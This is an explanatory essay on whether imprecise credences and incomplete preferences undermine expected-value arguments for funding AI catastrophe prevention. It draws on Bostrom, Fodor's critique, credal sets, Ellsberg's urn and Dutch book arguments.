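# Imprecise credences and incomplete preferences in expected-value arguments about AI catastrophe

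## The expected-value argument about AI catastrophe and two objections to it

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced artificial intelligence kills all humans or permanently takes control of the future from them. People who want society to spend heavily on preventing one often use an expected-value argument. They take the probability of the catastrophe, or the amount by which some action would lower it, and multiply it by the number of lives at stake. Because that number is enormous, they conclude that even a small probability justifies a large effort. The method comes from decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they do not know what will happen, and it requires a probability and a value for every outcome that matters. Some critics deny that people have a single probability for something as unfamiliar as an AI catastrophe. Some critics, often the same ones, deny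 that people can rank all the outcomes, which they would need to do to give each one a value.

### Credence, value and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. On the standard view, it is a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), and a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. Those axioms require credence 1 in any proposition that must be true. They also require that if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. So a rational person with credence 0.1 in human extinction this century has credence 0.9 that humanity survives the century.

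The value of an outcome is a number for how good it is. Philosophers disagree about what should go into that number, but the simplest arguments about catastrophe just count lives saved. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a rescue boat has a 0.5 chance of saving ten people and a 0.5 chance of saving two. Its expected value is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 2) = 6 lives, which is the average number saved per trip over many such trips. According to the standard theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value.

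The theory also assumes completeness, the axiom that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. This assumption is easy to miss because it is implicit in assigning a number to every outcome. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so anyone who assigns these numbers has already ranked every outcome against every other.

### The argument

With these terms, the argument runs as follows.

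1. About 8 billion people are alive, and human extinction would kill all of them.
2. Some available action, say a research project on AI safety, would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million.
3. In expectation the project therefore saves 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives.
4. The same money, spent in the best other way, would save fewer lives in expectation.
5. People ought to choose the option with the highest expected value.
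6. So they ought to fund the project.

Step 4 depends on how much it costs to save a life by other means. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use a figure of about $4,000 for the average cost of saving a life by distributing insecticide-treated bed nets in malarial regions. If the safety project costs $4 million, spending the same money on bed nets would save 1,000 lives, and the project would save eight times as many in expectation. The project would still break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by only one in 8 million.

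The calculation so far includes only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has done the most to quantify that loss. Bostrom calls what is at stake the "cosmic endowment", meaning everything humanity's descendants could do with the matter and energy they could reach by settling space. *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's book, builds up the estimate in stages. A planet that supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, each living a century, would have 10¹⁶ lives. If one star in ten has or could have such a planet, the stars that fast probes could reach would support around 10³⁵ lives. The largest figure assumes that computers running emulations, which are software copies of human brains, replace bodies. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one of the book's chapters, puts the endowment at a minimum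 of 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough for 10⁵⁸ emulated lives at 10²⁷ operations each.

The project's one-in-a-million reduction then has a very different expected value depending on who counts:

| Lives at stake | Number | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 8 × 10⁹ | 8,000 |
| A million more years on Earth, 10 billion lives a century | 10¹⁴ | 100 million |
| A billion people on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion |
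| Humans on planets around the reachable stars | 10³⁵ | 10²⁹ |
| Emulated humans using the whole endowment | 10⁵⁸ | 10⁵² |

Using only the 10¹⁶ figure, Bostrom concluded in 2013 that cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (one in 100 million, a hundred times less than the project in the example) is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. Thorstad quotes this passage in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* to attack it. The arithmetic is correct, but Thorstad argues that estimates of this kind inflate the value of reducing the risk. This can happen in the table, because each row assumes that humanity, once it has survived AI, goes on to have the whole future described. If every century carried a 20% chance of extinction from any cause, humanity would last five centuries on average, and at 10 billion lives a century the second row would shrink from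 10¹⁴ to 50 billion.

Defenders can answer that nobody knows the risk will stay so high, and that a small chance of a vast future is enough for the argument. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate this with a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way. That alone adds at least 10³² to the expected number of future people, and how a person spreads the remaining credence over smaller futures barely changes that number. This strengthens the conclusion, but it also makes the total depend almost entirely on a person's credence in the scenario with the least evidence.

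### Fodor's critique

James Fodor raised both objections to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Critique of Superintelligence*, a series of five posts on the Effective Altruism Forum dated 13 December 2018. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Fodor reconstructs the book's case as seven premises. Four of them lead to what Fodor calls the AI Doom Scenario, in which people build a machine far more capable than themselves, nobody can stop it, it captures the cosmic endowment, and it uses the endowment for ends that humans do not share. The other three are that work on AI safety has a non-trivial chance of noticeably lowering the probability of that scenario, that the expected value of such work is therefore exceptionally high, and that effective altruists should direct much of their money and talent to whatever has the highest expected value. Fodor remarks that Bostrom's book barely discusses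 the last two premises, and that they come from the effective altruism movement.

Most of the series disputes the earlier premises. But Fodor sees that a defender could accept all of those criticisms and still argue that preventing so large a loss might be worthwhile, even if the catastrophe is very improbable. So the last post examines the step of multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the size of the loss.

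Fodor doubts that any specific number describes a person's credence in abstract claims about the nature and likely course of AI. People who know the field often do without one. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, and it is not obvious that he had a number such as 0.07 in mind. Fodor adds that incomplete preferences, incomparable outcomes and suspended judgement are very hard to fit into the standard theory. Most radically, Fodor questions why credences of this kind should obey the probability axioms at all. The usual defence is the Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money for anyone whose credences break the axioms. Fodor considers this defence irrelevant to claims about a superintelligence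 in the distant future, because nobody could enforce a bet on one.

Fodor covers all of this in one paragraph of the post and refers readers to the philosophical literature for the details. Fodor aims only to show that premises about expected value need a defence they had not received. Fodor does not conclude that AI safety is a bogus issue, and thinks it deserves more attention from society at large, though less from effective altruists.

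A reader replied in the comments that no formal system properly describes human beliefs, because they are messy products of the nervous system. The reader added that people can still choose a rational system for making their beliefs more consistent, and may as well choose one that does not plainly go wrong when someone offers a Dutch book. Fodor answered that many people would find the standard theory's own demands irrational, especially that they assign a precise probability to everything and never suspend judgement.

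The commenter is right that the absence of exact numbers in people's heads does not refute a theory of how they ought to reason, just as children's mistakes in addition do not refute arithmetic. But this reply does not answer another version of the objection, which is that the evidence about AI may be too thin and too mixed to single out one number. If so, a person who settles on 0.03 when 0.01 and 0.08 fit the evidence equally well has claimed to know more than the evidence supports, and an ideal reasoner would avoid such a precise credence. Fodor and the commenter left open whether rationality requires a single number even when the evidence does not single one out.

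### What each objection does to the calculation

A person can have either problem, the missing probability or the missing ranking, without the other. To start with the probability, suppose a funder cannot say that the $4 million project lowers the risk by one in a million, only that the reduction is between one in a billion and one in a thousand. The expected number of lives saved is then between 8 and 8 million. Bed nets would save 1,000, so step 4 holds at one end of the range and fails at the other. If the range ran from one in a million to one in a thousand, every number in it would favour the project, and the lack of a single number would not harm the argument.

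The argument also faces a problem if the funder has exact probabilities but cannot rank all the outcomes. This seems a minor worry when only people now alive count, since nearly everyone ranks those people's survival above their extinction. It becomes serious further down the table, where future beings also count. One commenter on Bostrom's passage at the forum LessWrong imagined a future of swarm-like societies in which individuals lack clear identities and may not be what has value, and asked how anyone could weigh that future against one full of human-like beings. A person might judge that neither future is better but also that they are not exactly equal in value. That person's preferences are then incomplete, so they cannot be represented on the single numerical scale that the expected-value calculation requires.

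Fodor's doubt about the probability axioms goes further than either problem. Someone who refuses to assign a single probability to extinction can still accept the axioms as limits on which probabilities are reasonable. For example, they can insist that each probability they allow for extinction and the corresponding probability of survival add up to 1.

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are unknown or only partly known. A roulette player faces risk because the pockets on the wheel can be counted, while someone betting on whether two countries will be at war in thirty years faces ambiguity. The funder seems to face ambiguity too, even when forecasts of AI catastrophe include figures. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives a 10–20% chance of catastrophe but, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner 2026), has also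 said that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

### Objections that accept the inputs

People often raise three other complaints about the expected-value argument alongside these two. Someone can make those three complaints without doubting that the probabilities and values exist.

The most common objection is that the probability is too low. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten million has still given the kind of number the argument needs, so the dispute is over evidence. Many researchers no longer think the chance is low. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5% or more. By September 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more,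 according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These figures measure the level of the risk, whereas step 2 concerns a change in it, but the level determines what share of the risk the project must remove. The project would have to eliminate a risk of one in a million entirely, but would need to remove only one part in 100,000 of a 10% risk.

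Others accept the number but hold that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, since otherwise anyone who promises a large enough reward can dictate what they do, as in Pascal's wager and its modern version, Pascal's mugging. This objection applies to very small probabilities, however precise they are. It would apply to a lottery ticket's tiny chance of winning even if that chance were known exactly, but not to the credence of someone who says only that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 50%, which is vague but not tiny.

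Aversion to risk is different again. Bed nets will almost certainly save 1,000 people, while the safety project has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion and will otherwise achieve nothing. A funder who knows all of these figures exactly may still prefer the bed nets. Risk aversion does not clearly favour bed nets in general, though. A person who dislikes the prospect of having made no difference will choose them, but one who dreads the worst outcome for the world may pay extra to make extinction less likely, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the policy returns on average. Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case for prioritising the far future survives plausible forms of risk aversion. They discuss imprecise credences and ambiguity aversion separately, as part of the worry that people have no idea what their actions will do in the very long run.

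## Representing belief by a set of probabilities

The funder can say only that the safety project lowers the risk by between one in a billion and one in a thousand, but this range is still informative because it excludes a reduction of one in ten. The most common model of this state of mind keeps the probability axioms and drops only the assumption that a single probability function captures everything a person believes.

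### From possible states to a credal set

The model begins with a set of states, the different ways the world could turn out. The funder needs only three if the project cannot itself do harm: humanity goes extinct whatever the funder does, humanity goes extinct only if the funder withholds the money, or humanity survives either way. A proposition corresponds to the set of states in which it is true. For example, "Humanity goes extinct if the funder withholds the money" is true in the first two states.

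A probability function divides a total of 1 among the states, and the probability of a proposition is the sum of the shares of its states. A person with precise credences has one such function. A person with imprecise credences has a set of them, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set and Bas van Fraassen called a representor. Suppose the funder's set has three members:

| Function | Extinction either way | Extinction only without the project | Survival either way | Expected lives saved by the project |
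|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.01 | 0.000000001 | the rest | 8 |
| p₂ | 0.1 | 0.000001 | the rest | 8,000 |
| p₃ | 0.3 | 0.001 | the rest | 8,000,000 |

Adding the first two columns of numbers gives the probability of extinction without the project. Its smallest value, just over 0.01, is the lower probability, and its largest, 0.301, is the upper probability. Each function's probabilities of extinction and survival sum to 1, so survival has a lower probability of 0.699 and an upper probability of just under 0.99. The last column gives the resulting set of three expected values. The 1,000 lives saved by the bed nets exceed the project's expected value under p₁ but fall short of it under p₂ and p₃.

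The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) represents a person's beliefs as a committee in which each member holds one probability function. Whatever all the members agree on is true of the person. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* illustrates this with an example about snow in London. If every member gives snow on New Year's Day a higher probability than snow on Midsummer's Day, the person thinks snow is more likely on New Year's Day. If the members disagree about which of two events is more likely, the person has no view on the matter, and does not think them equally likely either.

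People often report only the interval for a proposition, such as "between 1% and 30%", but the interval contains less information than the set. Suppose the probability functions in a set assign extinction by 2060 probabilities from 0.01 to 0.2, and extinction by 2100 probabilities from 0.02 to 0.3. Each function must make extinction by 2100 at least as likely as extinction by 2060, because extinction by 2060 is also extinction by 2100. Someone who saw only the intervals could miss this, because they overlap. Different sets can even produce the same bounds for every proposition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* points out. For example, a set of two probability functions has the same lower and upper probabilities as the larger set that also includes every weighted average of the two.

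The lost information can determine which option to choose. Suppose one project would save exactly twice as many lives as another in every state where either saves any. Then every probability function in the set ranks the first project higher, no matter how much the two projects' sets of expected values overlap.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for credal sets comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a person chooses first between bets I and II and then between bets III and IV:

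| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, though experimenters disagree about how many. Suppose such a person assigns single probabilities r, b and y to the three colours and maximises expected value. The preference for I over II means 100r > 100b, so r > b. The preference for IV over III means 100(b + y) > 100(r + y), so b > r, which contradicts the first result. So no probability function fits both choices. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain them either, because all four bets have the same two prizes, and changing how much the person values $100 multiplies both sides of each inequality by the same amount.

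A credal set can describe what this person believes. Every probability function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3. Blue gets anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow gets the rest. Bet I then has an expected value of exactly $33.33 and bet IV exactly $66.67, while bet II ranges from $0 to $66.67 and bet III from $33.33 to $100. The popular choices, bets I and IV, are the two with a single expected value. Someone who picks the bet with the higher minimum expected value will make both choices. However, the credal set does not imply that rule, and decision theorists have proposed several others.

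Defenders of precise credences can accept the derivation and call the choices a mistake. On their view, nothing favours blue over yellow, so each colour should get probability 1/3, and the person should be indifferent in both cases. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest how the mistake could arise. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet may have rigged it, and a person who carries that suspicion over to the urn will avoid whichever bet the stranger could have spoiled. The urn case shows that no single probability function can represent a pattern of choice that many people stand by after reflection. Whether the pattern is reasonable depends on whether their evidence about blue and yellow supports a probability of 1/3 for each.

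### Comparing likelihoods without numbers

A credal set can be derived from comparative judgements as well as from betting. People often judge that one thing is more likely than another without having a number for either, and a person's numerical credences can be seen as a summary of such judgements. This raises the question of which judgements yield a single number.

The relation "at least as likely as" should be transitive, so that if A is at least as likely as B, and B is at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C. No proposition should be less likely than an impossible one. If C is incompatible with both A and B, then A should be at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C". Finally, the relation should satisfy completeness, applied here to likelihood instead of preference, which means that for any two propositions, the person judges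 at least one to be at least as likely as the other.

These conditions are not quite enough to guarantee a probability function. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) builds on the kind of classical theorem that, for finitely many states, uses a stronger condition about lists of propositions. Suppose two lists have the same length and, in every state, the same number of true propositions. The probabilities on each list must then have the same sum, so a person cannot consistently judge every proposition on one list at least as likely as its partner on the other and one of them strictly more likely.

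Richard Bradley (2017), in *Imprecise Bayesianism*, drops the assumption that people are "maximally opinionated", and with it completeness. Given the other conditions and a suitable coherence requirement, a set of probability functions represents a person's judgements. The person judges A at least as likely as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high a probability as B. Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard (2021), in *Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning*, modify a standard way of reasoning about likelihood from orderings alone. They prove that the modified version has exactly the same logic as sets of probability functions, and this logic differs from that of single functions.

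For example, suppose an AI catastrophe will happen before 2060, later, or never. Someone judges "never" at least as likely as "before 2060" and at least as likely as "later", but cannot compare "before 2060" with "later". The credal set contains every probability function that respects the two judgements. Because "never" is at least as probable as each of the other possibilities, its lower probability is 1/3, and the other two each range from 0 to 1/2. The set therefore rules out a 70% chance of catastrophe before 2060, even though the person gave no numerical estimates.

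Completeness narrows such a range to a point, but it is a demanding requirement. A person with complete beliefs can say whether an AI catastrophe this century is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 100,000 of the million balls are red, and can do the same for every other number of red balls. These answers fix the person's credence to about six decimal places. Most people can answer for one red ball and for 999,999, but not for a wide range of numbers in between. Within that range, adding one red ball still leaves them without an answer, whereas it would settle the question if they had judged the two events equally likely. In a 2015 draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Richard Bradley argues that rationality does not require people to have opinions about everything. If he is right, these gaps are not a defect in reasoning.

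### The argument from evidence

Thinking harder will not produce a number if the evidence does not support one number over the others. This is a problem for a defender of precision, who could otherwise reply that people with gaps should think harder.

The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked. Keynes also separated the balance of evidence, meaning which way it points, from its weight, meaning how much of it there is. The evidence is balanced both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and for a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. A precise credence in heads would be 0.5 for both, but only the evidence about the first coin has any weight. The philosopher James Joyce argues that a theory of belief should represent this difference. A credal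 set can do so by assigning heads exactly 0.5 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second.

Evidence can also be plentiful but conflicting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes three tennis matches that Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin devised. In one, the spectator knows that the players are evenly matched. In another, the spectator has never heard of either player. In the last, the spectator knows that one player is far better but not which one. A spectator with precise credences might give the player who serves first a 0.5 chance in every match, although the three situations are very different. In the last match, the interval is wide even though the spectator knows something important about the players, so the width of an interval does not measure a lack of evidence.

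Levi held that a person who declines to give a number need not be confused, since they may see clearly that a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley held that careful reasoning cannot extract a most probable hypothesis from evidence that contains almost no information. Mark Kaplan objected that a person who adopts precise credences anyway is "not giving evidence its due". On this view, precision is the wrong ideal for such cases, whereas its defenders think it is an ideal that people miss because they lack computing power or self-knowledge.

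Even precise credences can produce a range. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.8 that people will build an AI system able to overpower them, and 0.5 that such a system would have dangerous goals if they built it with present methods, but doesn't show how the two are related. If these are treated as separate propositions, the probability that both are true is between 0.3 (0.8 + 0.5 − 1) and 0.5 (the smaller of the two credences). Multiplying the credences to get 0.4 assumes that the propositions are independent.

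The argument for representing belief by a set of probabilities is strongest when there is no symmetry between outcomes from which to derive a single probability. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger pulling a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste from a bag, then asks how confident a bystander should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Unlike a coin of unknown bias, the bag has no obvious set of equally likely cases. AI catastrophe is more like the bag than the coin, because people have relevant evidence but no agreed way to convert it into a probability.

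Even those who accept credal sets disagree about how far the argument goes. Joyce holds that a credence should be no sharper than the evidence requires, so a precise credence can be irrational. Others hold only that rationality permits imprecision. The strictest proposal, which Roger White defined but did not endorse, requires the credal set to cover every chance that the evidence leaves open. A case that Mahtani describes shows that this is too strict. Someone picks a coin at random from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads is matched by one equally biased towards tails. The chosen coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The evidence leaves every chance in that range open, but it seems to support a credence of 0.5. So credence in an event need not be imprecise just because its objective chance is unknown.

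### Hidden, averaged and fragile credences

Defenders of precision can try to explain the same cases without credal sets, for example by appealing to poor introspection. People often associate this explanation with the statistician I. J. Good, who compared the mind to a black box. The box contains a precise probability function, but its owner can observe only some of its outputs, such as "X is more likely than Y". A set of functions then represents guesses about the contents of the box. Levi claimed instead that a person may know their own mind perfectly and find no precise function there. Ellsberg's urn distinguishes between these views. If the person who prefers bets I and IV had a hidden precise function and maximised expected value, some function in the set would fit both choices, but none does.

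A credal set also differs from a probability distribution over probabilities because it assigns no weights to its members, so they cannot be averaged into a single credence. With a distribution, a person could treat all 61 possible mixtures in the urn, from 0 to 60 blue balls, as equally likely. The average number of blue balls is then 30, so the person's credence in drawing blue is exactly 1/3. Similarly, someone who gives 30% credence to a risk of 1% and 70% to a risk of 10% has an overall credence of (0.3 × 0.01) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.073. Each of these people has one number to use in an expected-value calculation, however uncertain they feel.

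The most serious rival to imprecision is a precise credence that new evidence would easily move. Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, recommends this model for questions about the far future. The coins show how it works. One family of rules for learning, which Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, sets out, gives the credence in heads after h heads in n tosses as

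(γλ + h) / (λ + n)

where γ is the starting credence and λ measures how strongly it resists evidence. Let γ be 1/2 and λ be 2. For the coin nobody has tossed, a single head moves the credence from 0.5 to 2/3. For the coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses, another head moves it only from 0.5 to about 0.505. Precise credences can therefore represent the weight of evidence after all, in how they would change.

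Fragility also defeats a quick argument for imprecision. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847, and expects readers to find so many digits silly. A commenter replies that 0.5 is just as precise, and that the extra digits sound wrong because they suggest the forecast would barely move. That is enough to explain the reaction, but it doesn't answer Joyce's and Levi's argument, which concerns what the evidence supports.

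The two models give different advice. Someone with a fragile credence should often gather more evidence before acting, and Lewis thinks people concerned with the far future have done too little of this. Someone with a fragile credence who must act now should use their best guess, and even a slight advantage is enough to favour one option, whereas the imprecise model may favour neither. However, fragility cannot justify preferring a single bet on the well-tested coin to the same bet on the untested one, because both have the same expected value. A theory that gave extra weight to stable credences would justify that preference, but it would depart from standard expected value as much as a credal set does.

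Lewis also appeals to forecasting. In December 2017, knowing almost nothing about the politics involved, Lewis gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. None did, and forecasters who make quick, precise guesses about such questions usually do better than chance. Their success is good evidence against answering every hard question with "anywhere from 0 to 1". It is weaker evidence against a narrower range, such as 5% to 20%, which is also informative. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasting human extinction, so success with political questions supports precise guesses about extinction only if the two kinds of guess are similar enough.

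### Arbitrary endpoints

If the funder says "between 1% and 30%" to avoid the false precision of "10%", the range seems to replace one arbitrary number with two, since it is unclear why it should not be 0.9% to 31%. Carr (2019) makes this objection in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, arguing that the imprecise view includes an idealisation that exposes it to the same worry that motivated it. Without the idealisation, Carr argues, the view becomes a kind of precise view on which people are uncertain about what they ought to believe.

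*Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that a set's endpoints are partly arbitrary and that people's beliefs are vaguer than any set with exact boundaries, but argues that a set is still less arbitrary than a single probability function. Similarly, a map that draws a sharp edge around a mountain is inaccurate about the edge, but a map that marks the mountain as a single point is worse. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, also takes credences to be vague, and combines the precise and imprecise models to represent different aspects of them.

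The reply works when small changes to the endpoints don't change the conclusion. A range that starts at one in a million could start slightly lower, since the safety project breaks even at one in 8 million. The reply works less well when the lower end is close to that figure. The project does better than break even throughout a range that starts at one in 7 million but not throughout one that starts at one in 9 million, and no evidence about AI is precise enough to justify choosing one range over the other. Lewis makes a similar complaint about rules that require a comparison to hold under every function in the set. A single function can then block the comparison, and introspection is a poor guide to whether that function belongs in the set.

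This is a real problem, but vagueness explains it better than Carr's collapse does. If a conclusion depends on the exact edge of a vague range, it is sensible to treat the conclusion as unclear. Replacing the range with one number would make the conclusion look clear without adding any evidence.

### Averaging the set

Under the other proposal, the funder keeps the set, gives each function a weight, and maximises expected value as usual, using the weighted average of the probabilities. Lewis argues that people nearly always have some sense of which functions are more plausible, and that a rule that ignores this sense discards information.

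That is a fair criticism of a set that includes everything imaginable. But someone can find one function more plausible than another without having exact weights for them, and the average can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose the funder puts nearly all the weight on a risk reduction of one in a billion and the rest on one in a thousand. If the larger figure gets a weight of one in 1,000, the project saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, more than the bed nets. If it gets one in 10,000, the project saves about 800, fewer than the bed nets. A funder who cannot choose between these two weights still has a set of averages, so the original problem recurs with the weights.

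Giving every possibility equal weight still requires a choice, because the resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are described. In Seamus Bradley's version of van Fraassen's example, a factory makes cubes with sides of at most 2 metres, and nothing else is known about their sizes. Spreading credence evenly over lengths from 0 to 2 metres gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side of at most 1 metre. Such a cube can equally be described as having a face area of at most 1 square metre or a volume of at most 1 cubic metre. But spreading credence evenly over areas from 0 to 4 square metres gives a probability of 1/4, and doing so over volumes from 0 to 8 cubic metres gives 1/8.

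Some philosophers respond that one description is basic. If the evidence indicates that the factory chooses a length at random, equal weights should apply to lengths, and the probabilities of areas follow from those. This is reasonable for someone who knows how the factory chooses. Bradley distinguishes these known symmetries from ones that people assume only because they have no reason against them. When a symmetry is only assumed, a credal set can include, for each possibility, a probability function that favours it, and no function in the set has to treat all the possibilities alike.

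The funder faces the same problem but has no machine to inspect. Spreading credence evenly over risk reductions from one in a billion to one in a thousand gives an average reduction of about one in 2,000, or 4 million expected lives saved. Spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the range from one in a billion to one in 100 million gets as much credence as the range from one in 10,000 to one in a thousand, gives about one in 14,000, or roughly 580,000 expected lives saved. Both figures are far higher than the figure for bed nets, so the choice of spread doesn't affect that comparison. But if the money could instead save a million people for certain, maximizing expected lives saved would favor reducing the risk under the first spread and saving the million under the second.

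Averaging can also lose a judgment that every function in the set shares. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X and Y are independent under both of two probability functions. One function gives each proposition a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. The probability that both are true is 1/9 on the first function and 4/9 on the second, which average to 5/18. But the averaged probabilities of X and Y are each 1/2, so independence would require 1/4. Y is therefore evidence for X under the averaged function, although it isn't under either of the original two. That is reasonable if the functions are rival hypotheses, because learning Y supports the one with the higher numbers, which in turn supports X. It is a mistake if the functions together represent the beliefs of someone who sees no connection between X and Y.

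In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue that moving from an imprecise credence to a precise one can be rational even when the choice of number is arbitrary, but that an arbitrary move from a precise credence to an imprecise one is always irrational. If they are right, the funder can rationally settle on one in a million and use it to calculate expected value. But another funder with the same evidence can rationally settle on one in 100 million and buy bed nets, and the expected-value argument gives the second funder no reason to switch.

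## Betting, accuracy and learning without a single probability

A funder who keeps the whole range of probabilities, instead of choosing one, faces three objections. A bookmaker might be able to exploit the range, a single probability might be closer to the truth, and new evidence might change the range in ways that make no sense. If any of these objections succeeds, rationality requires a single probability even when the evidence does not determine one.

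### A small Dutch book

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti treated credences as prices. On this view, someone with credence 0.3 in a proposition regards $30 as the fair price of a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true, and will either buy or sell the ticket at that price. Suppose a forecaster has these credences about an international treaty to pause AI development:

| Ticket | Pays $100 if countries first sign the treaty | Credence | Price |
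|---|---|---|---|
| A | by the end of 2030 | 0.2 | $20 |
| B | between 2031 and 2040 | 0.3 | $30 |
| C | by the end of 2040 | 0.4 | $40 |

Tickets A and B cannot both pay, and C pays exactly when one of them does, so the probability axioms require a credence of 0.5 in C. A bookmaker can sell the forecaster A and B for a total of $50 and buy C from the forecaster for $40, which leaves the forecaster $10 down. If countries sign the treaty by 2040, the forecaster collects $100 on A or B and pays out $100 on C. If they don't, no ticket pays, so the forecaster loses $10 either way. If the credence in C were 0.6, the bookmaker could reverse the trades and make the same profit.

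Fodor is right that nobody could enforce such bets about a superintelligence in the distant future. Extinction is an even clearer case, because a bet that pays out when everyone is dead is worthless to whoever holds it.

The bookmaker can profit because the forecaster's valuations are inconsistent, and they would be inconsistent even if nobody ever traded. A and B together pay exactly what C pays, whatever happens, yet the forecaster values A and B at a total of $50 and C at $40. The same inconsistency can affect a funder who never bets. Suppose the funder would pay $20 million for a safeguard that works only if a catastrophe comes by 2060, $30 million for one that works only if it comes later, and $40 million for one that works in both cases. The funder would then spend $50 million on the same protection if the proposal describes it as two safeguards, but only $40 million if it describes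 it as one.

This reply assumes that two things together are worth the sum of what they are worth separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formal appendix makes this assumption explicit by supposing that the bettor is risk-neutral and values every extra unit of currency equally. The assumption is harmless for a few $100 tickets but much more controversial when the prize is the survival of humanity, so in the cases that concern Fodor, the Dutch book argument supports the axioms without proving them.

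### Separate prices for buying and selling

De Finetti also assumed that someone who is unwilling to buy a ticket at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this in 1961, and Walley later built a theory of statistical inference without it. On their approach, a person with a credal set buys a ticket only at or below the price matching the lower probability, sells only at or above the price matching the upper probability, and does neither in between.

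Suppose the forecaster's set contains two probability functions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| p₂ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Highest buying price | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| Lowest selling price | $30 | $30 | $50 |

If the bookmaker tries the original trades, A and B bring in at most $30 and C costs at least $50, so the bookmaker loses at least $20. The reverse trades cost at least $60 and bring in at most $40, so the bookmaker again loses at least $20.

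No other combination of trades can guarantee the forecaster a loss either. For any function p₁ in the set, the forecaster never pays more for a ticket than its expected payout under p₁, and never sells one for less. Each trade therefore has an expected gain of zero or more under p₁, and so does any combination of them. But a combination that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain under every probability function, so the forecaster can never accept one.

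The forecaster will pay up to $10 for A alone, $20 for B alone and $40 for C, although A and B together pay the same as C. These prices are limits on what the forecaster will pay, not estimates of what the tickets are worth, so they do not repeat the original mistake. A is worth as little as $10 only under p₁, and B is worth as little as $20 only under p₂, so no function in the set values the pair at $30. A forecaster who is offered both tickets at once can pay up to $40 for them, just as for C.

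The envelope theorem gives a result in the other direction. A person's buying prices for gambles are coherent, in Walley's sense, exactly when they are the lowest expected values that some set of probability functions gives those gambles. So without de Finetti's extra assumption, the betting argument leads to a credal set. A single probability function is the special case in which buying and selling prices are always equal.

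Someone who refuses to give a single probability for an AI catastrophe can therefore still keep the probability axioms and avoid a Dutch book. Giving up the axioms altogether may lead them to value the same package of bets at two different prices, as the forecaster did.

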